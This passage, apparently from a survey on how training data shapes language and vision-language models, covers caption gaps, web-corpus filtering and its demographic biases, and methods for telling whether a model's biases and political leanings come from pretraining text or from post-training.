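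Then they tested models with multiple-choice questions about images. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, trained only on LAION. Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on richer captions and can answer questions in words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Skill | Share of LAION captions | Small OpenCLIP | Large OpenCLIP | Molmo (7 billion) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
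| Spatial | 0.1% | 30.6 | 26.0 | 87.6 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43.4 | 60.0 | 83.8 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 25.0 |
| Temporal | 0.2% | 58.5 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 50.0 |

People got everything right. Open models were on average 54 percentage points behind them.

OpenCLIP scores worse than guessing on negation because of how the questions are designed. Each question offers four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". The adjective fits the picture in the three wrong captions but not in the correct one. A model that ignores "not" will look for a caption whose adjective fits, and so will choose a wrong answer.

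The researchers compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size, amount of training data (from 80 million to two billion pairs) and length of training. More computing power brought no improvement on spatial or temporal questions. It helped very slightly on negation, where the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but matching people at that rate would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The researchers acknowledge that they are extrapolating and that the trends could break at much larger scales.

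Captions from other languages did not help much either. A version of OpenCLIP that was also trained on translated captions did slightly better on negation but worse on the other three skills, and its counting score fell from 43.4% to 23.3%. Speakers of other languages notice different things in a picture, but they seem to leave out the same four kinds of information.

### Why colour and counting come apart

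The colour and caption results do not conflict, because the tests measured different abilities. The colour test required GPT-3 and PaLM to recall general facts. A banana's typical colour is the same in every book, so a recipe, a children's story and a remark about ripeness can all help a model learn it. The number of people in a photograph is specific to that photograph, and no other page gives it, so a model has to learn to count. For that it needs many pictures with captions that state the right number, but people do not write such captions.

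Colour also transfers from one object to another more easily than time does from one event to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model that has seen a colour word and an object word often enough can work out the combination, even if it has rarely seen them together. But scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning one does little to help with the other. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* gives this as the reason that vision-language models can handle yellow bananas but still struggle with time.

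How often a skill appears in captions only partly explains how well a model learns it. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million examples, which would be enough for many purposes. Molmo's training captions contain more negation than spatial relations (3.2% against 2.2%), yet it scores 41% on negation and 88% on spatial questions. One likely reason is that Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects in pictures, which help with position and counting but not with negation.

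The training objective also contributes. OpenCLIP learns by matching each image to the right caption in a batch. If only one caption mentions a dog, the model can match it to the image without using words like "left of" or "not". The objective therefore does little to teach the model these words, even when the captions contain them. Some researchers blame the objective for most of the failures and try to correct it by adding wrong captions that differ from the right one by a single word. OpenCLIP's results cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the captions, because all its versions share both.

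Stronger evidence that habit keeps these things out of captions comes from an experiment with people. The researchers asked crowd workers to caption the same 100 photographs under four different sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets (COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data), and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four skills. These are the numbers of captions out of 100 that used each one:

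| Skill | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | The study's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People added mainly what the instructions named. Asking for negation and time made people mention them much more often, so people don't leave them out simply because they are hard to put into words. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which ask for numbers and positions, elicited almost nothing about time. Asking for at least 50 words per caption roughly doubled spatial relations and counting but produced no negation or temporal relations.

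Captions written by a model have the same gaps. Much of LLaVA-1.5's training text came from GPT-4, which was instructed to include counts and positions, but many of its answers were wrong, such as "left of" where it should have written "right of". Developers who train one model on another's captions can therefore pass on this weakness.

There is little evidence that better captions produce better models, though one would expect them to. The researchers could not afford to build a large training set with their own instructions. Instead, they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of ordinary examples it reached 50.7%, so the extra counting examples added only 3.7 points.

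Other models show that size is not the only way to close the gap. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, with seven billion parameters, answered 98.3% of the spatial questions correctly, while the LLaVA model with nearly twice as many parameters answered 61.7% correctly. The leading closed models in the study also did well on most skills. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial questions and 97.0% on temporal ones, but only 64.7% on negation. These models date from 2024, so their scores do not show what current models can do. Their developers keep the training data private, so it is impossible to tell whether size, better captions or some other part of training made the difference. The reason for a newer model's mistakes is just as unclear. It may miscount the people in a picture because captions seldom give the number, or because the part of the model that processes images cannot tell the people apart.

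## Which texts do collectors and filters leave out?

Much of what people do write and publish never reaches a model. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built to train a model called T5, came from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published one of the first detailed accounts of such a corpus and released versions of it with some of the filters switched off:

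| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Finished corpus | 365 million | 156 billion |

About 11% of the English text survived filtering. Much of the rest was not worth keeping. C4's rules delete any line that has fewer than three words or no punctuation at the end, and any page with fewer than five sentences. This removes menus, buttons and placeholder text, but it will also remove most ingredient lists and many lines of verse.

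Most web corpora go through similar steps, though the order varies. A crawler downloads pages and an extractor pulls out the text. Software then identifies the language, removes duplicates, applies blocklists and scores each page for quality. Finally, the developer decides how much weight each source gets in training.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Site owners can list the parts of a site that each crawler should not visit in a file named robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. An owner can allow Google's search crawler but disallow GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, or CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl.

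In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced the robots.txt files of about 14,000 sites back to 2016. These sites had supplied text to the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Sites that completely blocked at least one AI-related crawler held about 1% of the tokens in these corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. For the news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

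Each developer lost less than these figures suggest, because they include every site that blocked at least one crawler. Among C4's largest sites, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, those that blocked Common Crawl 13.3%, and those that blocked Meta 4.1%. The blocks came too late to affect C4, but a developer who obeys them in later crawls will get less of the recent news and forum discussion, and a larger share of company sites and shops. It is unclear how much this matters to users. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sites, but fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations that Longpre and colleagues sampled seemed to be about news. However, facts from news articles can help a model answer many other questions.

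Websites have continued to block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of websites disallowed CCBot, and *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a figure of 10.6% of the top million sites disallowing GPTBot. These are shares of sites, so they cannot be compared with the shares of tokens from 2024. Some newspapers with licensing deals, including the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so the missing texts now differ between developers.

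Misinformation sites are much less likely than reputable news sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the gap had widened over time. *Who sets the consent signal?* reports that 60.0% of reputable sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, and that popularity alone does not explain the difference. The comparison did not test whether models trained on the remaining text repeat more falsehoods.

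Sites that block crawlers can also lose readers. *terms.txt* (2026) explains that robots.txt cannot allow a crawler to index a page for search while forbidding it to use the page for training. More than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that do both, so a site whose owner blocks them to prevent training may also disappear from search results. Owners of small sites may allow these bots because they need the visitors.

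### Losses in extraction and language checks

A downloaded page is HTML, the code a browser uses to lay out the page. The extractor has to find the main text among menus and advertisements, and it often damages formulas, tables and program code. *AICC* (2025) describes an extractor that uses a language model to preserve them. The choice of extractor also affects which pages pass the later filters, since those filters are applied to the extracted text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran three extractors on the same pages, applied the same filters afterwards and got different sets of pages.

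*Dripper* (2025) compares two models with a billion parameters each, trained on text from the same crawl snapshots with only the extractor changed. The model trained on the better-extracted text did better on tests, especially of general knowledge and reading comprehension. A model may therefore be bad at reading tables because an extractor scrambled the ones in its training text, even though people published plenty of them.

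The next step discards pages in the wrong language. C4 includes a page only if a classifier rated it at least 99% likely to be English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested four such classifiers and several quality filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. One classifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site associated with East Asia as one from a site associated with Northern Europe. It removed only about 5% of pages overall, so it kept most East Asian pages. But the pages in the study had already passed a looser English test, so the study may have missed further losses.

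Lucy and colleagues found two reasons why some pages got low English scores. Classifiers mislabeled English as another language when it contained many local names or product names, and some pages really did mix languages, for example by giving the same text in English and Chinese. Pages from Asia still got the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. A country's wealth made no significant difference.

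Crawls are uneven even before this step. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled from C4. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites may use foreign servers, so the true gap is probably smaller.

For languages other than English, developers' choices matter as much as the web's own imbalance. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, report that text in these languages made up 4% of the training data for Meta's LLaMA, 7% for GPT-3, 22% for Google's PaLM and 71% for BLOOM, an open multilingual model. The content of web text also differs between languages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that Romanian web text had more on finance, health and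 politics than English web text, and less on software. *propella-1* (2026) found large differences in commercial content and information density among six European languages in FineWeb-2, a corpus built using one procedure for all of them. A quality threshold that suits German may therefore be too strict for Finnish.

Removing duplicates is less controversial. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) treats two documents as copies if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 words or tokens). This removes most extra copies of texts such as privacy policies and song lyrics.

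### Blocklists

Some blocklists contain web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that OSCAR, a multilingual corpus, bases its adult-content filter on a list that schools use to control internet access. The list has about 3.7 million adult entries, including some for social networks where only part of the content is adult.

C4 removes any page that contains even one word from a list first made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Going by the table above, the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. The filter is therefore more likely to remove long documents than short ones, whatever their subject.

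Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages with terms for sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages with the other identity terms they checked. They read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of the removed pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

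A classifier trained on tweets estimated each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. This step alone made a page in White-aligned English about 1.6 times as likely to be kept as one in African American English.

However, the dialect labels are unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check texts that the same classifier had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and some of the 42% must have been similar junk. But Deas and colleagues also used a program that detects grammatical constructions, such as "he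 running" for "he is running", and all 17 constructions it covers were less frequent after the blocklist was applied.

### What counts as quality

Most quality filters are now classifiers. A developer picks a reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia, and trains the classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score

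score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web(x) how common it is on the web. A page that is equally common in both scores 0.5, and one that is nine times as common in the reference set scores 0.9. The developer keeps the pages with the highest scores. A page can be typical of the reference set and still fail, if the web has plenty of pages like it.

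OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended as examples of high-quality text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. The filter scored opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

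Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a one-point higher score, and all the demographic factors together explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools. The analysis did not control for the articles' topics, so some of the gap may be because pupils in wealthy areas write more about national politics.

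The filter's quality score agreed poorly with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. For essays from an English exam, the question predicted the filter's score far better than the student's mark did.

Lucy and colleagues found that filters also treated adults' websites differently depending on their subject. When set to keep only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, a filter modelled on Reddit users' recommendations kept 43% of those from game developers' sites. When set to remove only the bottom tenth, it removed 31% of those from home inspectors' sites. A filter trained on Wikipedia favoured the sites of sopranos and composers. Individuals' pages were kept more often than companies', although the researchers had expected the opposite because companies have professional editors.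 Company pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Newer filters have similar weaknesses. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open corpus, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles, and about 7% of them went from rejected to accepted.

Developers then set the mixture weights. GPT-3's training mix was about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages recommended on Reddit, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. The training data for Galactica, Meta's model for science, was 84% academic text, and half of PaLM's mix was conversation and social media. A source with a tiny weight has little influence on the model, even though weighting deletes none of its text.

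### Audits of newer corpora and filters

Deas and colleagues estimated the share of documents containing African American English in 12 open corpora. It ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, and was highest in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering. For comparison, they added FineWeb-Edu, which comes from a larger corpus, FineWeb. The share in FineWeb-Edu was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. The classifier they used makes errors, so these figures are more useful for comparing corpora than as totals.

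Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on equal numbers of texts in African American and White Mainstream English, and 13 gave the African American texts lower scores. Most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday African American speech above tweets and song lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, and the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. The text that remains can also misrepresent the dialect to a model. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect.

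Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to pages from an August 2024 crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. The filters for offensive words and toxic language removed women's names at higher rates than men's, partly because they removed sentences about pornographic actors. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful content make women more underrepresented, but the effect was small. C4's word list lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. A quality filter based on Reddit users' recommendations removed far more text and removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women, which raised women's share to 24.7%. A corpus that has been through both kinds of filter could therefore have a larger share of women than the raw crawl.

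These audits cover open corpora. Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones contain less information about filtering than those from a few years ago. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check what the filters removed.

### From the corpus to the model

Developers filter raw web text because it is full of spam, repeated notices and broken formatting, and models trained on filtered text perform better. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text that had passed filters of varying strictness. For most reference sets, stricter filtering improved results on a test of school science questions. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, the strictest filtering made results worse, probably because the text had become too specialised. A Llama 2 model given extra training on Romanian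 text also did better when that text was filtered.

Test scores only partly measure the effects of filtering. The best results on the science test came from using the test's own questions as the reference set, so part of the gain is from choosing text that resembles the test. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests contain hardly any African American English. A filter could therefore remove all of it with little effect on the scores.

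To show that a filter changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ only in the filter. Longpre and colleagues did this in a 2023 study with a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models. Removing low-quality pages improved question answering, even though it left less text to train on. It also made the models produce more toxic language. Removing toxic pages reduced toxic language but made question answering worse.

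The first result makes sense because text that scores high on quality can also be toxic. In the same study, books scored high on quality but were also the most toxic kind of text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the Reddit-based quality filter kept 55% of all sentences from web pages but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Longpre and colleagues used the same program, Google's Perspective API, to filter the training text and to score the models' output, so some of the improvement in toxicity may be specific to what that program counts as toxic. Developers can also filter by subject, although removing text about AI brought only marginal gains in *Alignment Pretraining*.

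There is less evidence about who gets left out. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model built on T5 linked Jewish people with positive descriptions more often than it did Arab people. In C4, T5's training corpus, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues say this does not prove that the text caused the model's bias. The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles, so a corpus with a different mix of sources would be a good way to test the cause.

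The audits of dialect, region and occupation examined corpora and filters without training models on the results. A model would probably handle African American English worse after a filter removed much of it from the training text, but this is an inference. Longpre and colleagues experimented with C4's word list in 2023, but they tested for toxicity and question answering, not dialect. C4 is available with and without the word-list filtering, so researchers could train the same model on each version and compare how well the two handle African American English.

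## How can researchers tell whether the text or the training is the cause?

Training the same model on two versions of C4 would be a strong test, but each version needs its own pretraining run, which few researchers can afford for a large model. Most researchers use cheaper tests that rule out fewer other explanations. In the weakest, they only look for links between the text and the model's behaviour. In stronger ones, they compare a model at two stages of training, or repeat part of the training with one thing changed.

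### Counting patterns and tracing outputs

The simplest test is to count a pattern in the corpus and compare the count with the model's behaviour, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with mentions of years. A match makes the text a plausible cause, but something else may have produced the behaviour. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) examined which news sources models prefer and counted documents that contained both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the sources. But the models' training text was not public, so the researchers had to use other corpora that probably overlap with it. A model can also learn a newspaper's reputation from documents that never use that phrase.

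In tracing, researchers start from something the model wrote and look for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all the training text of three OLMo models for word-for-word matches. For the largest model, OLMo 2 32B, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples. The tool's index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matching stretches of the model's answer, keeps the most unusual ones and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

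Searching the training data for text that matches a model's output can suggest which stage of training to look at. When OLMo solved a competition math problem, one line of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. But the model might have produced the same line without training on that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause.

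Word-for-word matching also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match. Political opinions are even harder to trace, since people can express the same opinion in many ways. If a model makes an error because people seldom write something down, there is no source document for matching to find.

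Influence functions come closer to identifying a cause. They estimate how an output would have changed if a training document had counted slightly more. For a document z and an output y, the estimated change in the loss on y is in proportion to

−∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(y) are gradients, which show how the loss on the document and on the output would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. H describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative result means that more weight on the document would have made the output more likely. Liu and colleagues thought the calculation required too much computation for trillions of tokens. It also estimates the effect of small changes, so it predicts poorly what would happen if a whole kind of text were missing.

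### Comparing a model before and after post-training

A behaviour that is already in the base model cannot have started in post-training. If it appears only afterwards, post-training is probably the cause. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models, each from a different developer. They wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two letters and swapped the countries to cancel out any preference for a letter.

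Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training moved Chinese developers' models towards China and Western developers' models away from it. With only seven pairs, that could be chance (p = 0.125), and Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

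Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have revealed preferences the base models already had. Base models often do not answer questions, so a test that compares them with post-trained models can miss what the base models have learned. The Mistral base model gave the answers A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its result is very weak evidence about its preferences. The Qwen base model put more than 99% on the two letters and still showed no preference. This makes a hidden preference less likely in Qwen but does not rule one out, because a model can pick a letter without making much use of the story.

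Fine-tuning can bring out something that is not in the fine-tuning examples. The OLMo 2 model that van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned on examples without years still settled on 2021, which it had almost certainly learned in pretraining. Someone who compared only the base and fine-tuned models could easily have concluded that the fine-tuning examples taught the model that year.

The second problem is that recent web text contains the output of earlier assistants. People have posted chatbot answers online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and later crawls collect some of them. A new base model trained on these pages can pick up a habit that began in another company's post-training, so the habit comes from published text but not from human writing. Developers also deliberately include assistant-style examples in midtraining, as they did with Olmo 3.

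In Bladon and Bent's study, six of the seven base models were close to neutral between countries and showed much stronger preferences after post-training. The exception was GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which had strong preferences before post-training and much weaker ones afterwards. The researchers suspect that its "base" version had already been trained on instructions, but they could not check.

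The two problems lead to opposite mistakes. When a tendency learned from the corpus stays hidden until post-training, researchers can wrongly attribute it to post-training. Avoiding this requires a test that works equally well on the model before and after post-training. When the corpus contains chatbot output, researchers can wrongly attribute to human writing a tendency that began in post-training. Using a corpus collected before November 2022 largely avoids this mistake.

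The choice of test can change the conclusion. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews studies in which post-training reduced bias when the question stated a person's race or sex, but not when the model had to infer it. In one study, models showed little prejudice when the text named a race but substantial prejudice when the text was written in African American English, especially after fine-tuning with human feedback. A researcher who used only direct questions would conclude that post-training had removed the bias.

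### New seeds and swapped fine-tuning data

Training also involves chance. A random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, although it cannot identify the cause.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, combined new seeds with a swap of fine-tuning data. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had built the tests for 30 of them in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, with 1,000 cases for each. Each case contains two versions of the same question, one neutral and one with an addition that should not affect the answer. In the test for anchoring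 (relying too much on a number one has just seen), the model plays a manager deciding what percentage of some equipment to use for a new purpose. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people.

The two base models were OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. Both have public fine-tuning data, and for some biases their fine-tuned versions err in opposite directions. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations with an assistant, while T5's dataset, Flan, contains single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 models. To save computing power, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA,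 a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but some changed direction. For OLMo with Tulu-2, the score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds. Averaging across seeds helped, and the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Researchers who train one model of each kind and compare a single bias could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect.

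The effect of the swap is easiest to see with belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. These are the scores on logically valid arguments for each of the three seeds:

| Base model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5-11B | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

All six OLMo scores are negative and all six T5 scores are positive, whichever dataset the researchers used. Most biases did not separate the models so clearly, so Itzhak and colleagues also compared all 32 biases at once. They listed each model's 32 scores in what they call a bias vector and measured the distances between these vectors. They then grouped the models by base model, by fine-tuning data and at random, and checked how well each grouping fitted. For comparison, they used the k-means algorithm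 to look for the best two groups without any information about the models' origins.

One measure of fit is the silhouette score. For each model it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b the average distance to those in the other group. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The researchers repeated the analysis with 6,000 numbers per model, one for each of the 200 scenarios used to test each of the 30 biases:

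| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Distance within groups, 32 scores | Distance between groups, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.034 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.066 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model fitted clearly better than grouping by fine-tuning data. In the analysis with 6,000 scores, the k-means groups matched the base models with only two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and fine-tuning makes only small adjustments.

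The effect is real but modest, with models that have different base models only about 12% further apart than models that share one. Fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant effect in the analysis with 6,000 scores. LoRA may have made fine-tuning look weaker than it is. On the belief bias test in the table above, the version of T5 that Google fully fine-tuned on Flan scored 0.50, compared with about 0.10 for the LoRA versions.

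To check for this, the researchers tested six models that other groups had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations. Grouping by base model again fitted better, with a silhouette score of 0.096 against 0.014 for grouping by fine-tuning data. This is encouraging, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so grouping by base model would have a one-in-ten chance of fitting best even if the base model made no difference.

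The larger problem is that pretraining involves more than text. OLMo and T5 trained on different text, but they also differ in size, internal design and training task. OLMo predicts the next token, while T5 fills in stretches cut out of a passage. Any of these differences could explain why their biases differ, and so could chance, because the study used one pretraining run of each model and varied the seed only for fine-tuning. Llama 2 and Mistral are closer in design, but their developers have not published their training text. The swap therefore suggests that the biases depend more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data, but it does not show that the pretraining text caused them.

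Itzhak and colleagues note that pretraining the same model on different corpora would test pretraining's role more directly, but they considered it too expensive. Their swap also covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it did not test the effects of human feedback or reward signals. A later section discusses those effects, with examples such as a model's odd tendency to mention goblins.

### Changing only the text

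If researchers pretrain a model twice and change only the text, any difference larger than the variation between random seeds must come from the text. Longpre and colleagues did this by changing how the text was filtered, and others have varied the writing about AI, as a later section describes. Researchers can use less compute by starting from a finished base model and continuing pretraining on different texts.

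In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied political opinions by continuing the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each of six corpora of similar size. The corpora contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. They gave the models the political compass test, which has 62 statements and scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models' scores in the same direction as the text. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03, on the liberal side, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

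Most of the changes were much smaller. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suggest that the new corpora may have been too small, or the extra training too short, to shift what the models had already learned. The experiment shows that text can change a model's political leaning, but post-training can change it too, so the experiment cannot establish where a particular chatbot's leaning came from.

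### Where do political leanings come from?

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, and nearly all the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series scored close to the centre, which seems to point to post-training as the cause of the lean.

But a model that picks answers at random also ends up in the centre, and the base models' results were almost indistinguishable from random ones. On average, 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the chatbots. When Rozado checked the program that sorted the valid answers, it agreed with his own reading on 56% of base model answers and 93% of chatbot answers. He called the base model results inconclusive, and pointed out that a leaning from the training text might show up only after fine-tuning, even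 if the fine-tuning was neutral.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used a better measure. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center and compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the answers with the answers of 60 groups of people. A score of 1 means that a model and a group have identical distributions of answers. These are some of the scores for two OpenAI models, davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which had post-training with human feedback:

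| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while the post-trained model was closest to liberals and people with high incomes. The post-trained model was also less like every group in the table than the base model was. One reason is that it usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, while people in any group disagree with each other.

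OpenAI's post-trained models most closely resembled groups similar to the people who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model, many of whom were young and had college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for these models. AI21 Labs' post-trained model stayed close to the same groups as the company's base models, so post-training does not always move a model towards liberal opinions.

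Fine-tuning on a fairly small amount of text can shift a model's political leaning. After Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens of right-leaning text, political tests placed it on the right. He also suggests that ChatGPT's leaning may have spread to other chatbots through developers who fine-tuned them on its answers, but he doubts that this could explain the leanings of all 24 models he tested.

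Later studies have found a slight lean in base models too. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) added three methods that use longer pieces of writing. He compared the models' wording with speeches in the US Congress, classified their policy recommendations, and measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. Base models leaned left on all three, though much less than chatbots did, but again came out near the centre on the orientation tests. This difference suggests that the tests had missed a real tendency, although Rozado warns that base models' writing is often too incoherent to measure well.

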